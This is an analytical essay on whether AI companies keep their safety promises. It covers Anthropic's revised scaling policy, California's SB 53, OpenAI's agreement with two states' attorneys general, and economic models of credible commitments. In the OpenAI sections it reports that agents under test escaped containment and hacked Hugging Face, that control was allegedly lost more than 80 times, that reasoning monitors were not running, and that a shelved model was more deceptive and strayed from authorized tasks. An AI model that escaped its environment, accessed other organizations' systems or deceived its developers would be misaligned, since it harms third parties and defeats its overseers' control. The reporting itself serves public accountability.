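| If Anthropic cannot make a model safe enough | Pause, unless a rival is about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards | Delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors have strong protections |
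| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic's own future requirement | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Plans for future safeguards | Stricter levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of nonbinding goals |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular public report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also agreed to make a significant effort to match any better protection a competitor uses, if it can do so at a similar cost. Anthropic mostly assesses itself, but outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee the company has also been able to request a review.

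Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if the company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company also found its thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer prove that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that it was high. More thorough laboratory trials took so long that newer models were available before the trials finished.

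Anthropic also said that no company could meet some of the future requirements alone. It cited the research organization RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund report another justification, that the old policy discouraged honesty. Admitting that a model had passed a threshold could have forced an expensive pause, so the company had an incentive to conclude that the model had not passed it.

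These are serious problems, but the argument from competition was not new in 2026. The old policy already had an exception for cases where rivals were less careful. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it was tested, and acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

Critics call this a broken promise. They say people took jobs at Anthropic or defended the company because they believed it had bound itself to stop, and that a commitment is worthless if the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Defenders of the change reply that Anthropic always described the policy as a living document, that the exception was public, and that the aim was to build support for regulation. Williams and Freund criticize both the old policy and the new one. They write that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding, but conclude that it is better to drop a promise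 openly than to keep one the company would not honor.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as breaking a promise. The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic changed its policy, not that it released a model the policy prohibited. The data center company in Haskell County could likewise withdraw without a breach, but the county would not get its 50 jobs. People who relied on Anthropic to pause have also lost something, even if the company had reserved the right to change the policy.

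Anthropic never traded the policy to a government for a concession. It said it hoped the policy would lead to laws. The White House commitments contain no promise to pause, but Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain one. Signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic did so at length, so version 3.0 probably complies with the letter of that agreement.

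Anthropic's current policy is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the Seoul pledge. It lets the company proceed even when the overall risk from AI is high, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control makes no exception for what competitors are doing.

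Nine months after dropping its commitment, Anthropic still stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause on November 30, 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposed principles for legislation, so the pause was part of a case for binding rules.

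The pause is some evidence that a company may act cautiously without a formal commitment, and Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic unlikely ever to pause. But the pause covers only the general release of models, while the old commitment also covered training. It also does not appear to be a new rule. On December 2 Anthropic (2026) still listed July's version 3.4 as its current policy, in which the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing when it has no obligation to.

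*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. This suggests investors did not expect the pause to do much damage, though one day's trading is a poor guide to the damage a long pause could do.

Anthropic has also met at least one of its new goals early. By January 2027, it had planned to build a system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished the system in October 2026, after comparing it with reward programs that ran from April to September. The goal was specific and dated, and Anthropic had said in advance that it was only moderately confident of success, but the company judged the result itself.

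### From pledge to law

After vetoing California's first bill, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. In September 2025 the legislature passed a narrower bill, SB 53, which he signed. The bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

The largest developers must now publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, though they may redact trade secrets. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties. Critics have already accused OpenAI of violating the law.

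SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. The industry had objected strongly to the liability provisions in the bill that Newsom vetoed, so their absence from SB 53 roughly indicates what the industry gained by opposing that bill. The companies' pledges were only one of their arguments against it, and legislators later used the same pledges as a model for SB 53.

The European Union's AI Act similarly places binding duties on developers of advanced models, and a code of practice explains how they can meet them, including by writing a safety framework. Wiener's office says companies give their safety plans privately to an EU agency, while California's disclosures are public but less detailed. Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own helped shape the EU and California rules and New York's RAISE Act. It now has a separate compliance document for these laws, so its legal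 duties do not disappear when it revises its voluntary policy.

The companies have also used the European rules to argue about American ones. In August 2025, OpenAI told Newsom that it intended to sign the EU code and asked California to align its rules with "emerging global standards" to avoid duplication (OpenAI, 2025). It had similarly pointed to federal efforts when it opposed the 2024 bill, but its argument was stronger this time because the EU code was backed by a binding law.

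California has turned only some of the voluntary promises into law. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and Wiener's office does not describe any requirement to hold back a dangerous model, which Anthropic once promised to do. Wang and colleagues could only give a zero to a developer that published nothing about protecting its weights, but the attorney general can now sue a large developer that publishes no safety and security protocol.

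## Legally negotiated safety undertakings: the OpenAI case

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's plan to restructure. In return, OpenAI accepted written conditions on who controls it and how its directors make safety decisions. This is the clearest example so far of safety promises exchanged for a government concession. Unlike the White House commitments, these conditions were ones the states could go to court to enforce.

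### Why two states had a say

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit controlled a for-profit company that ran the business. In 2024 OpenAI planned to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Under that plan, the nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business.

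Charities hold their assets for the public, so state officials can step in when a charity plans to give up control of something valuable. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, here "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in that state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. If OpenAI had gone ahead with the recapitalization over their objections, it would have risked a lawsuit from one or both.

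In a letter to Bonta in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) defended its restructuring as a way to pursue its mission while competing with companies that care only about private gain. But that year it also dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, which Delaware credits to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

It is easier to judge what OpenAI would have done without government intervention than what companies would have done without tax breaks, because OpenAI had announced its first plan, which did not include nonprofit control. The attorneys general may not have been the only cause of the change, since OpenAI also faced public opposition and a lawsuit from Elon Musk, an early investor. Still, this is better evidence that a government changed a company's behavior than anything that came of the White House commitments.

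The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new corporation and received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. Critics told CalMatters that the for-profit side could still end up making the decisions.

### The terms and how to enforce them

California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding from October 27, 2025 (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Delaware secured nearly the same terms as a condition of its Statement of No Objection.

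| What OpenAI promised | What makes it enforceable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them | Special shares, known as Class N, carry this power | The nonprofit's board may give up the shares |
| On safety and security, the corporation's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The rule is in the corporation's charter | Someone would have to prove why the directors acted |
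| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model | A contract with the corporation gives the committee a right of approval | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| The nonprofit gives the states 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission | California can review the change with outside experts, at the nonprofit's expense | Notice is not a veto |
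| Both headquarters stay in California | The promise is in the memorandum, and a move requires 21 days' notice | Directors' other duties take priority |

The safety committee can stop a model's release even if it falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the corporation's board meetings but cannot be a board member. OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and senior managers must be available to meet California officials every quarter.

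The headquarters promise is weaker than its announcement suggested. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta described "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". The memorandum makes that commitment subject to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission and to the directors' duties under Delaware law. The notice clause would also have little purpose if OpenAI could never move.

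The memorandum also mentions jobs, much as the Haskell County agreement mentions the need for a tax break. Its opening recitals credit OpenAI with thousands of jobs and over $1 billion a year in economic impact in California, and say that the company will keep hiring there. None of the numbered terms requires OpenAI to provide any jobs or sets a minimum for the foundation's charitable spending.

If OpenAI breaks a term, California can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted. OpenAI can't withdraw unless the state agrees in writing. However, the memorandum provides for no fine or clawback if OpenAI breaches it, so the state would probably have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply.

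California's decision not to object was also conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it. If OpenAI left out something important, Bonta could argue that the condition had failed. But the state had most of its bargaining power before it agreed, because undoing a restructuring after investors have put in their money would be much harder for a court than billing a data center for unpaid tax is for Texas.

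The memorandum applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general. Other groups probably can't sue under it the way the NAACP could under the Clean Air Act, so they have to persuade an official to act.

### The first year, term by term

Not For Private Gain (2026), a review that two advocacy groups published in early September, rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. The groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, regard the restructuring as "a major loss for the public".

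| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters, nonprofit control, the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Notice to the states, regular meetings with officials, the committee's right of approval |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions, resources for the nonprofit, a majority of independent directors |
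| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Board committees, a second nonprofit-only director, the annual report |

Although the reviewers were critics of the deal, they found no term that OpenAI had definitely broken. They could confirm full compliance with only five of the 20 terms. "Presumed compliant" means that they saw no sign of a breach, which is weak evidence of compliance with terms that OpenAI carries out in private. Bonta's office may know more from its meetings with the company, but neither side has published what they discuss.

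#### Terms OpenAI has met

The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. Under the memorandum, the second director must be a "current" nonprofit director, which, read strictly, could mean someone already on the board in 2025. But Delaware's announcement requires only that two directors serve solely on the nonprofit's board, and even OpenAI's critics accept that Christiano's appointment satisfies the term.

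The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements on control "but not the intent". Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards, so they are responsible for the mission in one role and have to consider investors in the other. The report card also calls the appointment last-minute and says it looks like public relations. The appointment was in fact made six weeks early, though soon after a serious safety failure.

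EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that includes the advocacy group Economic Security California, apparently wrote the report card. The report card cites its writers' own letter to Bonta from May 2026, the same month EyesOnOpenAI sent him one. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether its governance was independent enough.

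Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the safety committee had formally requested delays to two models and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. It is still unclear which models these were or what risks the committee saw.

#### Disputed terms

The most serious dispute is over the rule that safety decisions must serve only the mission. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the incident, and that the incident raises doubts about whether the corporation is putting the mission first.

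The doubts are reasonable, but an accident does not prove a breach. The rule covers what directors consider, and managers can run a careless test without any director weighing safety against profit. To show a breach, a state would need evidence of what the directors knew and why they acted. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee had heard about earlier escapes.

The corporation must also give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, but the reviewers found no sign that anyone is employed to help it oversee safety. OpenAI could be providing help that outsiders can't see. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the nonprofit had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". His testimony seems inconsistent with an agreement that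 put the nonprofit in charge of safety oversight.

Whether OpenAI has kept its promise of an independent board depends on how independence is defined. Chief executive Sam Altman is the only manager on the board, but other directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers or have investments in the industry. The memorandum excludes directors whose interests could compromise their judgment, but it leaves the corporation's board to decide which directors those are.

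The critics also seem to disagree about whether OpenAI has changed its mission. Not For Private Gain found no public change since the restructuring, while the *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of quietly removing safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. They may be discussing different texts. The memorandum protects the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing a description of the mission elsewhere might not breach the memorandum.

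#### Terms nobody outside can judge

By early September 2026, OpenAI had not published its first annual report, which was due around the end of October. The reviewers wanted the report to explain what counts as a safety decision and when the committee had intervened. They could not confirm that the corporation had set up the three board committees it promised. They also asked whether the nonprofit's powers would survive a sale of shares to the public, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

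The foundation's stake had grown to nearly $200 billion by then, and the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, or about half a percent of the stake. The law would require a private foundation to spend 5 percent, but the memorandum lets OpenAI's nonprofit choose the amount.

### The Midas Project's allegation

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, separately requires OpenAI and the other largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

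In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. The company said it would assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It would then place the model in one of three risk tiers for each danger. Forlini found no such tiers in OpenAI's safety documents for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

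OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. But that framework has no category for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face incident had just highlighted.

Anyone can read the documents and check whether they contain the tiers, so the factual part of this allegation is unusually strong. The legal part is less certain because OpenAI may argue that its other tests meet the law's requirements. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or $3 million for three, which is trivial for a company whose nonprofit alone holds a stake of nearly $200 billion.

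The Midas Project had made a similar claim in February about a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The two sides disagreed over whether a high cyber risk was enough to require extra safeguards, or whether the model also had to be able to work independently for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected the watchdog's reading but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the model couldn't work independently in that way and so didn't need the safeguards.

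A law that binds a company to its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's May framework a "watered-down version" of its older one. In the older framework, OpenAI says it will stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger and will work with outside testers. The newer one omits the promise to stop and says only that the company "may" seek outside input. OpenAI describes the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. Whatever the reason, OpenAI made weaker promises in the document that California can enforce, much as data center companies promise far fewer jobs in contracts than in announcements.

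### California's lawsuit over safety claims

Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, weeks after announcing a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. On November 16 the state sued. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both the corporation and the foundation, which the state had insisted should oversee safety.

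The state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, while knowing that its precautions were inadequate. OpenAI has admitted some of the underlying facts, but no court has yet ruled on the accusations.

| Statement | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | Admitted |
| Monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run during the tests | OpenAI | Admitted |
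| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing | California, which says OpenAI told its officials so | Alleged admission |
| OpenAI's assurances about safety were misleading | California | Alleged |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | California | Alleged |

The significance of the figure of 80 depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. The term could cover both an attack on another company and a minor escape that staff stopped at once.

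OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His objection has some basis, since Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. However, it judged OpenAI's incident "arguably the most serious", and the fact that a problem is common in the industry does not excuse a misleading assurance about it.

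The state does not appear to be suing OpenAI for breach of the 2025 agreement. The lawsuit's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its introduction sets out the case without mentioning the agreement. The state could still use the agreement as evidence, for instance to show that OpenAI knew how important safety was to officials.

Bonta may have chosen these laws because the state can prove a deceptive business practice by comparing OpenAI's public statements with what the company did, whereas enforcing the mission-only rule would require showing what the directors considered. This approach could also matter for other developers, because it lets a state sue over a public safety claim even if the company never signed anything. For example, a company that misleads people about keeping a voluntary commitment may break consumer law.

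California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices the state calls dangerous. These remedies would go well beyond anything in the memorandum.

Other officials have used different powers. Fifteen states were seeking information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

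### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its developers' intentions. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

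This is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI always puts growth first. Shelving a finished model is expensive, and competitors were releasing their own. Acting on a bad result also suggests that the company's safety tests were not only for show. The decision fits Kolter's testimony about earlier delays and the company's pause in some training that summer, when Astra's hacking abilities approached the critical level.

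It is harder to say whether the 2025 agreement made a difference. Reuters attributed the decision to internal tests, and the safety committee's part in it is unclear. OpenAI was also under investigation, and Bonta served the subpoena the same week the news broke. The company may have acted because its governance worked, because another accident would have been disastrous, or because the model was not good enough to sell. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so the decision did not delay its releases for long.

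The decision also doesn't refute California's accusation, because a company that is careful about what it sells can still be careless in its own laboratory. The lawsuit mainly concerns how OpenAI tests models before release, and the Hugging Face incident happened during testing.

On the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot program to expand outside scrutiny. Four organizations, including the evaluator METR, will examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring at a secure site in the company. Altman had spoken of "employee level" access for outside researchers, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. The pilot is voluntary, so OpenAI decides how much access the researchers get.

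According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the company has also asked Governor Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. Two years earlier, it had opposed a bill that included shutdown controls.

### Testimony, subpoenas and court orders

Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI at 83 percent on the White House commitments using only what the companies had published. That method can't detect misleading statements, so if California is right that OpenAI exaggerated its precautions, the exaggerations could have raised its score.

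Witnesses in court testify under oath and face questions from the other side, and each side can demand the other's documents. Without Musk's lawsuit, the public would probably not know that the safety committee had delayed two models or, less favorably for OpenAI, that the chair of both boards thinks of the nonprofit as a grantmaker. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, documents from the lawsuit showed that Altman and two colleagues held shares in Cerebras, a company to which OpenAI awarded a $20 billion contract about two months after signing the memorandum. Someone compiling an ordinary scorecard has no way to discover these shareholdings, which bear directly on whether the directors are independent.

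A state can subpoena information that a company would prefer to keep private, but it may not get a full answer. California says OpenAI replied to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with Attorney General Bonta. If they can't agree, a judge would decide what the company must hand over, which could take months. Officials also need to understand what they receive, and The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta's office is hiring more AI experts.

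A judge can also order a company to change its behavior, whereas researchers can only lower its score. But courts often decide cases on narrower grounds than the public wants. ArcaMax reported that the jury rejected Musk's lawsuit because he had filed it too late. The trial revealed a lot about OpenAI, but the verdict did not settle whether the company had betrayed its original mission.

Legal evidence is also selective. Lawyers look for failures, and a complaint contains only one side's account. The public learned about the committee's delays because a very rich competitor with a personal grievance took OpenAI to trial, and most companies will never face that kind of scrutiny. A researcher who compared OpenAI's court papers with another developer's press releases would probably conclude that OpenAI was worse, even if the two had behaved the same way.

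OpenAI is a single, unusual case. Because it began as a charity, it needed the states' cooperation, which gave two attorneys general a power they lack over most AI developers. Its first year under the agreement can't show how other companies would respond to similar terms, or whether a state could persuade them to accept any.

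## How much the record says about new promises

A legislator who learns that a data center company missed its hiring target may well doubt the next AI developer who promises to test its models carefully. The argument behind that doubt has four premises:

1. AI companies and their partners have broken or dropped many of their past promises.
2. The companies now making safety claims are the same ones.
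3. The new promises are of a similar kind, and companies have similar reasons to break them.
4. The cases people know about are typical.

If all four are true, governments should expect companies to break many of their new safety promises too.

### Testing the premises

Companies have broken promises, though less often than headlines suggest. Texas audited 20 data centers and found breaches at six. Companies averaged about 53 percent when Wang and colleagues scored them on the White House commitments, but they lost points for missing documents as well as for failing to act as promised. People still disagree about whether Anthropic broke its promise to pause or used its right to change that promise.

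The companies that received tax breaks for data centers overlap only partly with those that made AI safety promises. Texas audits data centers at their fifth anniversary, so nearly all the companies it has audited won their tax breaks by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Many data centers also belong to landlords who develop no AI. But six of the seven companies that signed the March 2026 pledge on power bills had already signed the White House or Seoul safety commitments. In a few years, researchers should be able to compare how the same companies treated both kinds of pledge. Nobody seems to have studied yet whether companies that miss job targets also break safety promises.

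Companies also have different reasons for breaking promises about jobs and promises about safety. Fifty workers might cost $5 million a year, which is little for a campus worth billions, so a company that can't reach 50 probably has a failing project rather than a plan to cheat. Holding back a finished AI model while rivals release theirs could cost far more, so a company that has kept every promise about jobs might still break one about safety. But it also has its own reason to be careful about safety, because a serious accident could ruin it, whereas creating 19 jobs in a county instead of 20 does it no harm.

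How useful a company's record is also depends on the kind of claim it is making. "We tested this model in a secure environment" is a statement of fact, and the company's past honesty is good evidence about it. "We will not release a dangerous model" is a promise, so whether the company kept past promises is relevant. "Advanced AI will be safe" is a prediction about a technology that nobody fully understands, and even an honest company could believe it and be wrong.

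The known cases are a poor sample. Kept promises rarely make news, so failures are overrepresented. But Washington and Nevada have withheld many of the records that would reveal a breach, so some failures stay hidden. Audits of every company in a program would avoid both problems, but only tax breaks currently get anything close to that.

### What one broken promise should change

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a single breach should lower a government's trust. Suppose half of all firms are reliable and keep 90 percent of their promises, while the other half keep 50 percent. A government that knows nothing about a firm should expect it to keep its next promise 70 percent of the time. (The Texas audits happen to have the same pass rate, but the two types of firm are invented.)

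If 100 such firms make one promise each, the 50 reliable ones break five and the other 50 break 25. Only five of the 30 firms that broke a promise, or about 17 percent, are reliable. The chance that one of the 30 keeps its next promise is about 57 percent (0.17 × 90 percent plus 0.83 × 50 percent).

| What the government learns | Chance the firm is reliable | Chance it keeps its next promise |
|---|---|---|
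| Nothing | 50% | 70% |
| It broke a promise | 17% | 57% |
| An auditor confirmed that it kept a promise | 64% | 76% |
| It has no known breach, but only a third of breaches come to light | 54% | 71% |
| It broke a promise about jobs, and the next promise is about safety | 33% | 63% |

The last row assumes that reliability on jobs carries over to safety at half of the firms and that the two are unrelated at the other half. If they were unrelated at every firm, the government could learn nothing about safety from the broken job promise, and the figure would stay at 70 percent.

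A clean record means little when breaches are hard to discover. Among the 100 firms, about 48 reliable ones and 42 unreliable ones would have no known breach, so the government could hardly tell them apart. About four promises without a known breach would provide as much evidence as one that an auditor confirmed was kept. Governments therefore have good reason to pay for audits even when nobody suspects a company.

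A firm can also recover from one breach. If it then keeps three promises in a row, with an auditor checking each, the odds that it is reliable return to slightly better than even.

All these figures depend on how much reliable firms differ from the rest. If reliable firms keep 80 percent of their promises and the rest keep 60 percent, one breach lowers the chance that a firm will keep its next promise only from 70 to 67 percent. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

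How much the change matters depends on the stakes. Suppose a safety rule would cost the public $1 billion and prevent $10 billion of damage if the company breaks its pledge. Relying on the pledge is cheaper only if the chance of a breach is below 10 percent. Every firm in the table is well above that, including the one with a confirmed success, so the government should want the rule whatever it thinks of the company's record. A county that can reclaim its tax with interest has much less to lose, and might sensibly sign with a firm that has a 57 percent chance of delivering.

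### Talk that costs nothing

The calculation treats every promise alike, but some promises are more believable than others, even from a company with no record. Economists have studied why since the 1970s.

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision affects both of them. In the model, the sender gives only a vague report, but the report can be more informative when the two want similar things.

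*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) works through a simple version that fits AI regulation quite well. Suppose a developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator, who considers every value equally likely, has to decide how freely the developer may release the model, on the same scale. The regulator wants the freedom to match the safety, while the developer wants 0.1 more.

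If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to each one, so exact figures aren't credible. The most the developer can credibly convey is whether safety is above or below 0.3. The regulator then grants 0.15, the midpoint of 0 to 0.3, or 0.65, the midpoint of 0.3 to 1. A developer whose model is exactly 0.3 safe would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. One with a safer model prefers 0.65 and one with a less safe model prefers 0.15, so no developer gains by lying. If the developer wants at least 0.25 more than the regulator would choose, the regulator can learn nothing from what it says.

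In the worst case, the speaker wants the same yes-or-no decision whether or not the statement is true. For example, in Haskell County's tax agreement, the company states that it would not build without the abatement. Every applicant has a reason to sign that statement, so the county learns nothing from it. Similarly, if a developer would prefer no regulation however dangerous its models are, a government learns nothing when the developer says they are safe.

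Such a speaker can sometimes give credible comparisons. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the customer to buy either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the customer raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. A regulator might likewise learn more by asking a developer to rank its own models by risk than by asking whether they are safe, provided the developer doesn't care which of them gets the extra scrutiny. That condition is hard to meet if one of the models earns most of the developer's money.

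Outside checks make a bigger difference. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. If outsiders can verify test results, a developer can't invent a good result, though it can still leave out a bad one. A regulator who knows the developer ran a test can then treat silence about the result as a warning.

### Promises that cost more to break

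A promise can also be credible because making it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how education could signal productivity in this way, even if it taught people nothing useful. In the paper's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer can't tell which is which. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5.

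Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education costs a less productive worker 1.5, which leaves 0.5, less than the 1 available without it. It costs a more productive worker only 0.75, which leaves 1.25, so studying is worthwhile. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer's rule is right. The rule works because education costs them less. If it cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

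A penalty for breaking a promise can separate firms in the same way, because a reliable firm expects to pay it less often. Suppose a tax break is worth $20 million to either type of firm in the earlier example.

| Amount due after a breach | Expected cost to a reliable firm | Expected cost to an unreliable firm | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | $10 million | Both |
| $60 million | $6 million | $30 million | Only the reliable firm |
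| $250 million | $25 million | $125 million | Neither |

A clawback that recovers only the tax, as in the first row, does not keep unreliable firms out. They have an even chance of keeping $20 million and otherwise end up where they started. To deter them, the amount due has to be more than $40 million, twice the value of the tax break. Interest doesn't help much, because it mostly makes up for the time the firm had the money. Texas also adds a penalty, but the penalty would have to be about as large as the tax to deter them.

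The example understates the value of clawbacks in that a firm may try harder to keep a promise once breaking it is expensive. But it also assumes that the firm can pay, which makes clawbacks look more effective than they may be. A company set up for one project may have nothing left to collect if the project fails.

Spence limited his model to people, such as job applicants, who are in the market too rarely to earn a reputation for honest signals. Microsoft and Google, by contrast, will need permits for decades, and governments may stop believing them if they lie. A company created to own one campus in one county is more like Spence's job applicant, so the county should rely less on the company's reputation and more on the penalty in the contract.

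### Who has already paid?

Once one side has paid or built, the other side has less reason to keep its word. The economist Raymond Vernon described this problem, which he called the *obsolescing bargain*, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies in foreign countries. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarizes his argument and the research that followed. Before a mining company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it, so the government can raise taxes or even seize the property.

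The theory fit the wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s, but even then some companies protected themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got none. Later studies of factories found much weaker support for the theory. In Mexico, the government's power over foreign carmakers was greatest before they entered, and the carmakers gained power once local suppliers and dealers depended on them.

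Data center companies now complain of something like Vernon's bargain. Washington has started taxing replacement servers, and Virginia has introduced a tax specifically on data centers' electricity use. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) calls it the first statewide tax of this kind in the US. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reported that such tax changes could raise the cost of new projects by 7 percent or more.

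But a data center is only partly like a mine. The building and its power lines can't move, but the servers wear out, and every few years their owner chooses where to put the next set. Eden and colleagues note that a company can protect its terms by offering a government a stream of new investment, and replacing servers provides one. A county that depends on data centers for much of its revenue, as Loudoun does, may have less power over them after they arrive, as Mexico did with its carmakers.

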